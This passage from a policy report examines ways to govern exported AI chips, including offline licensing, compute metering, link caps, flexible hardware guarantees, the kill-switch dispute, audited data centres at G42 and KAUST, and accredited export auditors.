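If an honest operator held no spare files, a power cut would idle all 4,000 chips until the regulator sent new ones. Spares protect honest operators from delays and outages, but they protect smugglers too. Owners might also hoard permissions in case renewals stop, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after the chip provides signed proof that it has used up its old ones.

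The chip's hardware also limits how short permissions can be. Petrie would record used permissions in fuses, microscopic links that a chip can blow only once, and guesses that a GPU may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip that runs without interruption for five years needs about 315 six-day permissions or about 60 thirty-day ones. If each permission uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could support the thirty-day schedule but not the six-day one. Every restart also uses a permission. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random request each time it starts, which the owner forwards to the regulator to sign. This removes the need for a permanent record and prevents the owner from stockpiling permissions, but the chip cannot restart until the regulator replies.

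A chip without permission can keep running at a much lower speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND design from January 2024 in which the GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance. The smuggler's 4,000 H100s would then do the work of about 40.

Offline licensing works only if the regulator knows when chips have moved. Otherwise, a smuggler who keeps applying in the Malaysian company's name will keep receiving permissions. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) therefore pairs offline licensing with a check such as location verification, which the regulator would use to decide whether to issue the next permission. If a timing check shows that the chips have moved, the regulator can refuse, and the refusal takes effect when the current permission expires.

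Chips that are already abroad would need a firmware update, and their owners have no reason to want one. Petrie proposes tying the update to the warranty or to BIS's presumption of approval for later purchases. Neither would have much effect on a smuggler who has no warranty and plans to buy elsewhere.

### Metering

Offline licensing needs a counter, and what the counter measures determines what rule it can enforce. Petrie chose clock cycles because every chip can count them and they track time in use. They do not distinguish between training a language model and simulating the weather. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list alternatives that say more about the work:

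| What the meter counts | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Movement of weights and training data |
| Data moved over fast links between chips | Training or running a model across many chips |
| Energy, or clock cycles | How busy the chip is |

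The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic, link traffic and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a governance meter, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance* rates them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Several meters together would be harder to spoof than one. If a chip's operation counter shows no activity while its power meter shows it running at full power, somebody has probably tampered with it, and Petrie would have the chip discard its remaining allowance.

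Counting operations on one chip is much easier than finding out how many went into one model. At a third of peak speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 350,000 H100-days, which could be 4,000 chips for three months or 1,000 chips for a year. The same chip-days could also have gone into thousands of unrelated jobs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose solving this with signed receipts. Each chip attaches a record of the operations behind every intermediate result it passes on, and the next chip adds its own. The finished model's receipt gives the total, which the system can reduce to a statement such as "fewer than 10²⁵ operations" that reveals nothing else about the model. The chips must also track where each result came from, or two chips that received the same result would both count the work behind it.

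Even an accurate total of the computing used to train a model becomes a worse guide to its ability each year. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would restrict more ordinary users.

### Caps on the links between chips

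A cap on links hinders training a large model more than it hinders answering users' questions, because training requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while answering questions takes much less traffic in and out of a cluster.

A cap on data leaving a group of chips can greatly slow training spread across several groups while barely affecting the chips' ability to answer users. In ordinary training, chips work on different data and pool their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, this means moving about 140 gigabytes per step. An H100 can send that to its neighbours in roughly a third of a second. At 1 gigabyte a second, a limit BIS once raised as a possibility for traffic outside an approved group of chips, it would take 140 seconds, and a training run needs many thousands of steps. If the same group of chips answered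 10,000 users at once, sending each of them fifty short pieces of text a second, its outgoing traffic would be about 2 megabytes a second, one five-hundredth of the cap.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to build such a group. In a fixed set, each chip works at full speed only with the chips assigned to it and shuts down if it detects an extra one. Data-centre chips fail fairly often, so the maker would need a secure way to admit replacements. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it connects to and limits their number to a maximum that only the regulator can change. Encryption could enforce either version, since a chip without the right key cannot read the data it receives.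 Nvidia's work on confidential computing across dozens of linked GPUs needs similar protection for the links, so commercial demand may produce some of the hardware anyway.

An owner could build a bigger cluster by compromising only a few chips and using them as bridges to carry the pooled corrections from one group to the next. The owner could also send the corrections through the servers' main processors, which is slower but avoids the restricted links.

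Better training methods are the larger threat to link caps. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case exchanging updates only every 38 minutes. If the 70-billion-weight model could tolerate the same interval, the 140-second transfer would take up about 6 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown that such methods can match the best centralised training, but the margin on which a cap depends is shrinking. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include fixed sets in their plan for a worldwide pause on large training runs, but they too doubt the long-term value of networking limits.

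A link cap also limits how fast groups of chips exchange data, whereas BIS's November 2026 rule counts a customer's total TPP. A Chinese customer who rented six separate groups of 128 H100s would have 768 chips, just over the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, even if the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. The supplier would still need a licence unless BIS wrote an exception for capped chips.

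### The flexible guarantee

Link caps may need rewriting as training methods change, and operation limits may need rewriting as models become more efficient. Because new chips take years to design, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a device whose rules officials could update without changing the hardware, and which nobody could bypass without ruining the chip.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which would place the AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller computer, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt them, sign records of them or block them. If someone broke the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The design keeps this tamper response separate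 from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Suppose the United States, Malaysia and Japan agree that nobody may use a certain group of exported chips to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations unless two of the three governments approve.

1. The governments sign firmware that contains the rule, and each guarantee processor checks the signatures before installing it.
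2. During training, the processors attach receipts to the results that pass between chips and add up the operations.
3. When the next operation would take the total over the limit, the processors look for a permission signed by two of the governments.
4. If there is none, they block the operation. Other work on the same chips continues.
5. Every three months, say, the processors require a firmware update, which may change the limit or add a rule. A device that misses the update stops or falls back to a restricted mode.

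The same hardware can give governments much less power. An owner could use it only to prove claims about past work, with no rule that blocks anything. Or the owner could accept a rule for a fixed period that they could not end early, which would let two rivals make matching promises. The designers also suggest a baseline of uses that always stay available, such as small clusters or models that the authorities have approved in advance, so that owners can still use their machines if a permission lapses. The baseline has to be right from the start, because owners could not reliably be made to install a correction.

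The researcher David Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious, with the chip checking every rule by itself and no authority needing to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this. The software and the enclosure would have to be almost flawless to be trusted unsupervised, so inspectors would still need to visit, which would require a register of owners and locations. The guarantee processor also can check only the computation, not what people do with the result.

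Rules based on model size also have a loophole. A developer could train several smaller models, each below the limit, and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. The chips could not easily detect that the models belonged to the same system.

### How ready the mechanisms are

The April 2026 ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance* are based on the state of the engineering. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear plan for building a "speculative" one. Where sources disagreed, the ratings reflect the more cautious view.

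*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that building the guarantee processor into the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. This is the most secure option and the slowest. Fitting the processor to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the network card, would be quicker but easier to defeat.

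| Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 | Main obstacle | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Requires R&D | Owners have physical access to the chip | Firmware version within a year (Petrie, April 2024); hardened version in 18 months to 4 years (CNAS, January 2024) |
| Metering of operations | Requires R&D | Existing counters offer little protection from tampering | None |
| Link caps inside chips | Speculative | No such chips exist, and training needs less traffic | None |
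| Link caps through outside networking | Near-term | Someone has to watch the cables | Minor changes to existing technology, given access to the site (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, November 2024) |
| Flexible guarantee | Requires R&D | Secure enclosure and rule-checking software | One retrofitted version in under two years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, November 2024); 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in versions to displace older chips (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025) |
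| Approval by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, and no answer to what happens when one party fails to respond | None |

Petrie's one-year estimate and the cautious 2026 rating for offline licensing differ mostly because they are based on different assumptions about the attacker. Petrie relies on Nvidia's description of the H100, which lists secure boot and rollback protection. He accepts that a skilled attacker with the right equipment might defeat the firmware on some chips, and aims to make this too expensive to repeat on thousands. He thinks offline licensing is easier to build than the cryptocurrency mining limit Nvidia added to its gaming GPUs in 2021, because the mining limit had to recognise one type of work. That limit is not an encouraging precedent for security, since Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it on one model.

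RAND found in a 2024 study that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack, and called for more research before anyone relied on such mechanisms in an adversary's hands. CNAS reached a similar view the same month and suggested starting with firmware limits, then moving to chips that show evidence of tampering, and then to chips that resist it. This suggests that a firmware licence would be useful soon for a Malaysian data centre that inspectors can visit, but much less useful for a cluster already in China.

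If the leading firms started at the end of 2026, the hardened version would be ready between mid-2028 and late 2030, according to the CNAS estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance* adds four years for the new chips to become widespread, which means 2032 at the earliest. Chips without limits will keep going abroad until then.

Making a licensing circuit reliable may be as hard as making it secure. If the circuit wrongly stopped each chip once in ten years, a cluster of 4,000 chips would have 400 false stops a year, more than one a day. A single stopped chip can interrupt a training run that depends on all the others.

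### Kill switches and backdoors

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security problems in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume only weeks before. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and it said that, according to American AI experts, the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It told the company to explain the risk and supply documents, but it published no evidence that the H20 could be located or shut down this way. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

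Five days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a longer answer, aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. Nvidia's GPUs, he wrote, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that no secret backdoor is good, because hackers and hostile states can also find any hidden way into a chip. GPUs are now used in hospitals, banks and power systems, so a single control over all of them would be a single point of failure. Some supporters of chip controls compare them to the functions that let people find or erase a lost phone. Reber rejected the comparison because the phone's owner chooses and controls those functions.

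His historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government would have kept copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in the design, few people bought it, and the project collapsed. CNAS also cites the chip, as an example of what chip governance should avoid.

The inquiry shows that a proposal alone can hurt sales. The Chip Security Act was only a bill, and it concerned location checks, yet it gave the Chinese regulator a public reason to question a chip already on the market. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that the authorities were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. It is hard to judge how much the security concern mattered, since Beijing also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips.

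Reber's technical argument is strongest against a secret command that switches a chip off. Offline licensing needs no such command. The owner knows about the limit and loads each permission, so a hacker has no incoming signal to imitate. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could forge permissions and keep smuggled chips running, but could not use it to turn off anyone else's chips. To stop honest users, an attacker would have to block new permissions until their spare ones ran out. If several regulators had to sign each permission, stealing one key would be useless. Theft of the maker's firmware-signing key would be more dangerous, but that risk already exists.

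The regulator, however, can stop every licensed chip by not issuing new permissions. Advocates differ on what to call this. CNAS wrote in December 2024 that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will and that it did not advocate one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues accept that a permission required for all use is effectively a remote off-switch. The delay depends on how long each permission lasts and how many spares a chip holds. A government that changed its mind would have to wait one to two months for chips in continuous use to stop if they had thirty-day permissions and one spare, but less than a week if they had six-day permissions and no spares. Shorter permissions disable a smuggled cluster faster and bring the system closer to the kill switch that Reber described.

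The main answer is to share the power among several governments, and the effect depends on how many must sign. If a signature from any one of five governments is enough, no single government can shut a chip down, but a smuggler needs only one friendly signatory. If all five must sign, each has a veto, so five governments could shut the chip down instead of one. A majority rule falls between the two. The advocates would also publish the design and let outsiders take apart sample chips to check that they match it, which meets the complaint about secrecy. But approval by several parties has the lowest rating in the 2026 study, so the safeguard most likely to reassure a foreign buyer is further from use than the licence it is meant to restrain. *Hardware-Level Governance* rates remote disablement as speculative on political grounds alone, and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency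 cannot switch off a member's reactors. Buyers would also still have a wider fear of depending on American suppliers.

The Chip Security Act avoids the dispute for now because one of its clauses rules out any requirement for kill switches or geofencing. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House committee's version also accepts companies' existing security practices and lets the Secretary of Commerce waive some rules to protect American competitiveness. Eastland reported that the bill changed little before negotiators cleared it for the defence package, so the clause has probably survived.

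A clause saying that the Act does not require a kill switch does not ban one, so Commerce could still favour chips with built-in limits when it grants export licences. CNAS recommended this in December 2024, proposing easier approval first for chips with location verification and later for those with offline licensing or link caps. A chipmaker could then refuse to add the limits, but it would lose the sale.

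## Audited operating environments

A chip in the approved building with a valid permission loaded will work for anyone who has an account. It will run a Chinese weapons laboratory's job just as it runs a hospital's, and only the data centre's operator can tell the two customers apart. Some consultants, officials and operators therefore focus mainly on who may enter the site, who may log in, what the operator records and who checks the records.

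Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) gives the fullest version of this view. Under the consulting firm's approach, which it calls "verification-by-design", the operator builds in checks from the first design decision, so that ordinary work keeps producing the records an auditor would want.

Audited operating environments need no new chips, whereas hardened limits built into chips may not be widespread until the 2030s. Audits also cover the customer, whom a location check cannot identify. Operators have a reason to cooperate, because a company that wants another 30,000 chips next year would risk losing them over one scandal. A shell company that plans to vanish after a single shipment has no such reason, so audits work best on operators who intend to stay in business.

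### From application to report

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia has written rules detailed enough to trace how a request to use its computers is handled. Its main computer, Shaheen III, has a CPU partition and a newer GPU partition. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covers the CPU partition and a smaller cluster called Ibex, but not the GPU partition, which arrived a year later. For example, a materials scientist at a university in Milan might want to simulate a battery on the CPU partition.

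KAUST will not consider a project until the applicant's university has submitted an organisational application, completed by someone with authority to sign for it. The applicant and everyone else on the project then submit individual applications. KAUST checks the university and each person against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties.

Checking customers against a list misses any company not named on it. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore may not be on any list, even though the chip rules treat it like its parent. An operator that wants to know whom it is serving therefore also has to trace ownership, and much of that information comes from the applicant. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) raises the same problem with end-use certificates, in which buyers declare how they will use the goods. A buyer who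 plans to divert the goods will not admit it, so someone has to check the declaration against outside records.

An operator that does not know its users may be unable to obey a new rule without cutting off everyone. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably tell the nationality of everyone whose software was calling the models, according to Alvarez & Marsal, so it switched both off for all its customers the same day.

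KAUST's 2024 rules are fairly open on nationality. Organisations from most of the world, including China and Russia, may apply for the CPU partition if they pass the screening and the export licence allows it. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are not in the permitted groups. The 2024 licence for a Microsoft-run data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was stricter. Verdict reports that Microsoft had to keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

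The scientist must then submit a project proposal, which KAUST's Research Computing Allocation Committee must endorse and the vice president for research must approve. Materials science is on the CPU partition's list of permitted fields. KAUST forbids military, national security and intelligence work, as well as work on weapons and on rockets or drones that could deliver them. Because the approval covers one project rather than general use, the operator can later compare what she runs with what she proposed. Access to Ibex is less restricted. KAUST faculty get it automatically, though outsiders need the committee's approval to use its GPUs.

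Only the account holder may use an account, and KAUST disables it after 60 days without activity. System staff normally install software, but if they reject a request, the user may install the program herself as long as it breaks no rule, so a refusal doesn't by itself keep a program off the system.

G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group that serves as the UAE's national champion in AI, has given more detail about what happens while a job runs. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes data centres in which the computing equipment is physically separate from the security cameras and cooling system, so breaking into a camera does not give an attacker a route to the servers. Sensors and logs cover everything inside, which lets G42 spot changes in computing levels that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

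KAUST checks the work through a progress report, which the project leader sends at least every three months. The report covers everything the team has done on the CPU partition and compares progress with the original schedule. Because project leaders describe their own conduct, the report is useful mainly if someone compares it with the machine's logs. KAUST deletes temporary files that nobody has opened or changed for 60 days, and it deletes project data two months after the allocation runs out unless the team applies again. A reviewer who became suspicious six months later would probably have only the logs and the reports.

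Suppose the logs show a researcher's account running at full capacity for three weeks, although she had proposed a few short simulations. Alvarez & Marsal's scheme requires staff who notice this to report it to their superiors, and the operator to report it to the licensing authority. KAUST's 2024 procedures provide for internal penalties, from loss of access to dismissal. According to the university's job advertisement *Export Compliance Coordinator*, its export compliance team sits in the office of the general counsel and works with the supercomputing laboratory, information security and human resources. The compliance staff are therefore outside the laboratory whose users they check.

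### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs its US-origin chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of physical, access and reporting controls. The RTE grew out of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, which gave Microsoft a minority stake and a board seat. The deal included commitments meant to address concerns among members of Congress about G42's links with Chinese companies.

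G42 had already begun to cut those links. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, based on a visit by American researchers in late 2024, reports that the company sold its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese firms. G42 also removed Chinese hardware that one of its representatives valued at $1.7–2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being thrown out. But Bloomberg found that the Chinese stakes had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. The UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate.

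The commitments are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft (2024) describes as a binding agreement between G42 and Microsoft, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists it among the country's commitments to the United States. If Microsoft's description is right, a breach would give Microsoft a contractual claim, while the US government's influence over G42 would come mainly from its control over the supply of chips.

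Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud company Core42, said at the Aspen Security Forum that the agreement led to the design of the RTE, The National reports. G42 says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government security catalogue, and include staff screening, strict authorisation rules, continuous logging and separation of regulated equipment. Semafor reports that G42 also screens customers and visitors and employs no Chinese nationals at the data centres.

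G42 and its supporters call the RTE a gold standard. When CSIS researchers toured a data centre that G42 and Microsoft were using, the companies' representatives made the more modest claim that its controls matched typical American commercial practice. The researchers saw nothing to contradict that, but they asked whether commercial security would be enough against a foreign intelligence service, which a guided tour could hardly have shown.

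The US government has relied on these arrangements without publishing what it expects of them. In late 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to make those requirements public. In July 2026 the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gave G42 and Core42 licence-free access to advanced chips until April 2027. Its preamble does not mention the RTE. Al Kaissi said G42 would keep the controls anyway, which makes them look more like company policy than a licence condition.

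G42 announced further controls in February 2026 under the name Assurance Compute Framework. The plan has three main parts:

- **A common operating picture.** This would be a continuous view of where G42's American chips are, who controls them and what G42 has authorised them to do.
- **Location checks.** G42 would verify that the hardware is physically where it should be. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool might supply part of this for Blackwell chips.
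- **Cryptographic tracking.** G42 would record how its regulated clusters use their computing power, with "token-level tracking and verification".

G42 does not define "token". It could mean the small pieces of text that a language model processes, in which case the system would measure how much work a model does. It could also mean a digital credential, in which case the system would record who had permission. Permission records would be more useful to an official trying to catch a disguised Chinese customer.

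Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 had agreed to the plan voluntarily and that it could become a model for other large companies. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg said the common operating picture could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to the clusters. Some of G42's customers may not want US officials to have that transparency. Semafor reports that the RTE arose partly from the UAE's worry about the US Cloud Act of 2018, which can compel American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* reports that Core42 sells the RTE as a "sovereign wrapper" for governments that want to use public cloud services such as Microsoft's. Customers who chose it to protect their data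 from American demands will want to know how much US officials can see.

### KAUST's Shaheen III

KAUST worked in the opposite order from G42, starting from the conditions in its BIS export licence and building controls for the GPU partition to meet them. A multidisciplinary committee had reviewed its computing projects since 2009, and KAUST added end-use screening, controls on AI models and rules for data. Alvarez & Marsal takes this as evidence that operators can adapt their existing institutions. Universities with an established project committee could probably copy this approach more easily than a new cloud company that accepts customers by credit card.

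The licence arrangement includes a third-party security consultant, a firm that the US Commerce Department approves to check an operator's compliance. Alvarez & Marsal fills this role at KAUST and says the consultant takes part from the design stage onward, has continuous access and reports to the government. Ammon News' *KAUST Unveils ‘Shaheen III,’ the Most Powerful Supercomputer in Middle East* says that KAUST took ownership of the GPUs from the manufacturer, HPE, in October 2025 and planned to start them up in early 2026. By the summer, researchers were using them for climate models, genomics and Arabic-language AI.

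Shaheen III ranked 18th on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2025 and 22nd in June 2026. Alvarez & Marsal cites the ranking as evidence that strict controls do not hold back performance. However, the list ranks machines by their speed on a standard calculation, which the operator can run without putting any outside user through the approval process. The time a researcher waits for an account would be a better measure of how much the controls hinder users, though neither measures whether the controls would stop someone from cheating.

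The firm's evidence on G42 is weaker. It credits the Assurance Compute Framework with two AI models, Jais 2 and Med42, but their makers announced Med42 in October 2023 and Jais 2 in December 2025, both before G42 announced the framework. It also mentions a highly ranked Core42 cluster, but that cluster is in Buffalo, New York, and its chips never left the United States.

Several of the features that supporters describe together are at different stages.

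| Feature | Where | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of staff and customers, separate computing network | G42 | In use by October 2025 |
| Monitoring for unusual computing levels | G42 | In use by October 2025 |
| Common operating picture, location checks, cryptographic tracking | G42 | Announced in February 2026 as a plan |
| Application forms, list screening, project committee | KAUST, CPU partition | In force since October 2024 |
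| Licence conditions with an outside consultant | KAUST, GPU partition | In use in 2026 |
| AI tools that review how customers use models | The most advanced sites, which Alvarez & Marsal does not name | In development |

The accounts of features in use come mostly from the operators and their advisers.

### Six control areas and what they cost

Alvarez & Marsal sorts the risks at a large site into access, diversion, use and output, and verification (the risk that nobody independent is checking). It then divides the work of controlling them into six "pillars." The last column gives an example of a problem each pillar might prevent.

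| Control area | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre and infrastructure | Uses biometric entry, divides the network and follows US security standards | An intruder reaches the servers through another system |
| Customers | Verifies identity before giving access and authorises each project separately | A front company opens an account |
| Personnel | Checks backgrounds, limits what each employee can see and watches for odd behaviour | A technician copies a customer's model |
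| Ownership and foreign influence | Discloses its ultimate owners, screens investors and controls changes in governance | A Chinese investor gains a say over who gets computing power |
| Supply chain and equipment | Tracks items by serial number from purchase to disposal and controls trained model weights | Servers leave for repair and do not come back |
| Monitoring and reporting | Logs continuously, escalates anomalies, reports to the government and admits an outside verifier | A customer's work drifts away from its proposal |

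The firm estimates that a typical large programme starting with no such controls needs 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified work at scale. It puts the cost at a single-digit percentage of the programme's total cost of ownership, or roughly $20 million to $180 million on a $2 billion programme. The main bottleneck is a shortage of specialists who know export law, AI security and cloud engineering and can also deal with regulators.

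Smaller operators would probably pay a larger share, because a company that rents out a thousand chips still needs staff to trace its customers' ownership and answer BIS, and those salaries do not fall with the size of the site. Under the time estimate, data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold in the November 2026 rule could not build the full set of controls before the February deadline for a licence if they have none now.

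Alvarez & Marsal discloses a financial interest in these conclusions and asks readers to weigh the analysis accordingly. It is KAUST's consultant, and it already works in outside verification, for which the paper recommends a permanent role. The practice's staff also helped design G42's RTE while at another firm, so the paper's claim that BIS treats G42's framework as a model for future licence conditions does not come from an independent source.

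Alvarez & Marsal is more cautious about how easily other operators could repeat the two cases. KAUST and G42 had support from their heads of state, years to plan, individually negotiated licence conditions, and steady expert advice. The firm expects the next operators to have less of all this, so it wants a standard route to approval.

### The Validated End-User programme

The United States briefly had a standard route for approving data centres to receive chips. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End-User programme in October 2024. BIS would examine a data centre once and list it by name and location in its regulations, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a new licence for every order.

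In return, BIS expected the operator to allow on-site reviews and commit to extensive physical and digital security, and it could ask the host government for assurances. Every six months the operator had to send BIS an inventory of the chips it had received, with the date each arrived and who took delivery, and a description of how it was using the computing power (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Foreign companies that re-exported chips under the programme also had to report every six months, so BIS would be able to compare the sender's records with the receiver's.

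The AI Diffusion Rule reworked the programme in January 2025, dividing approved operators into universal and national ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* called for a credible plan or a proven record on security, export compliance and respect for human rights. The authorisation stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, and Avellar and Grunewald still treated the inventory duty as current that September. A separate, older validated end-user scheme for foreign-owned chip factories in China ended in December 2025.

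Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule and would instead write new rules of a different kind. That same month, Alvarez & Marsal advised operators to build for a successor regime it saw taking shape. The November rule gives operators little guidance on what to build, because BIS has not published its criteria for granting licences.

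The inventories were useful in themselves. Avellar and Grunewald point out that ordinary record-keeping rules do not require a data centre to keep a running list of its chips. BIS knows from licences and export filings what a site has received over the years, but not what is there now. An inspector can tell whether chips are missing only by checking the room against a list.

### Accredited auditors

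BIS could not visit every site even with good lists of them. It has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, and it makes about 1,500 checks a year on the users of all controlled goods. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes requiring importers of certain goods to hire a private auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor could be a large accounting firm, an inspection company such as SGS or a new specialist. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. BIS could make audits a condition of licences or, as an incentive, exempt audited shipments from licensing.

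For chips, an audit would consist mainly of unannounced or scheduled visits. Avellar and Grunewald set out the steps:

1. The company sends the auditor its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the delivery records and the names of the staff who will act as guides.
2. At the site the inspectors check the guides' credentials, count the machines and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list.
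3. They test whether the equipment actually runs and look for altered labels, since smugglers have fooled inspectors with dummy servers.
4. They upload photographs marked with the time and place, and write a report that lists any discrepancies.

A cheaper check could be to have an employee carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video.

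Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is 420 visits in all. The figure depends on how widely the chips are spread, as a simplified case shows. If a million chips sat in 140 data centres of equal size and auditors picked one at random each time, the chance that they would never visit a given site is

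(1 − 1/140)⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.05,

which gives the 95 per cent, provided that every visit reveals a missing chip. If the same chips were in 1,400 sites of about 700 each, auditors would reach a given site in six months only 26 per cent of the time. Grunewald's plan sends inspectors more often to sites with more chips. This improves the average, but a smuggler could respond by using small ones.

Inspections would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for a technical inspection unless the auditor lives nearby. Even at ten times that price, auditing $2 billion worth of chips would cost $1 million a year, far below the $20 million to $180 million for a full operating environment of the kind Alvarez & Marsal recommends. But inspections would mostly establish that the chips are still with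 the approved user. An operator who rents them to a banned customer could still pass, because every serial number would be in place.

Avellar and Grunewald confirm that no accreditation system exists yet. Grunewald thinks three BIS employees could set one up in two to five months, and that six to fourteen could run it, though he stresses that these numbers are very uncertain. The work would resemble running the Validated End-User programme, which also required BIS to vet companies, read regular reports and withdraw approvals.

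In both models, the inspected company pays the inspector. Grunewald would have importers hire their auditors, and Alvarez & Marsal counts outside verification among the operator's largest costs. Auditors therefore have a reason to report too few problems, since reporting too many may lose them the next contract. A consultant who helped design the controls has a further conflict of interest, because a finding that they failed would reflect badly on the consultant's own work. Alvarez & Marsal proposes accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules but leaves their content open, saying that it should have no special say in deciding them.

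*Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways in which a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers' factories, and found that the brand's own employees did better audits and recorded more violations. Those employees worked for the customer, whose reputation was at risk, and not for the factory. BIS's few inspectors are the closest equivalent for chips. Nvidia also checks customers' sites, but it earns money from the next sale. BIS could keep private auditors and still weaken their incentive to please the client by choosing the auditor for each site and collecting the fee from the importer. Grunewald's proposal lets importers choose their auditors.

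## Controls on models and data

Checks on chips and buildings do little to stop people from copying a model or using it remotely, so some officials and companies want separate controls on the model and its data. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 140 gigabytes, which an office line of one gigabit a second can send abroad in about 19 minutes. The original stays where it was, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Other users don't need a copy, because developers let customers around the world send questions to a model running on the developer's own machines.

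The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that inspectors can trace by serial number. This is a serious objection to controls on models whose weights anyone can download. It matters less for closed models, where the developer keeps the weights and users query the model over the internet. The developer's servers are then a chokepoint, as long as nobody steals the weights.

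### When a model or its data is a controlled item

Export control lists mostly cover goods and the software and technology that go with them. In a 2026 analysis, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) worked out how this applies to AI under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states agree on common control lists. An algorithm, training data set or trained model can count as software or as technology, and a different test applies to each category.

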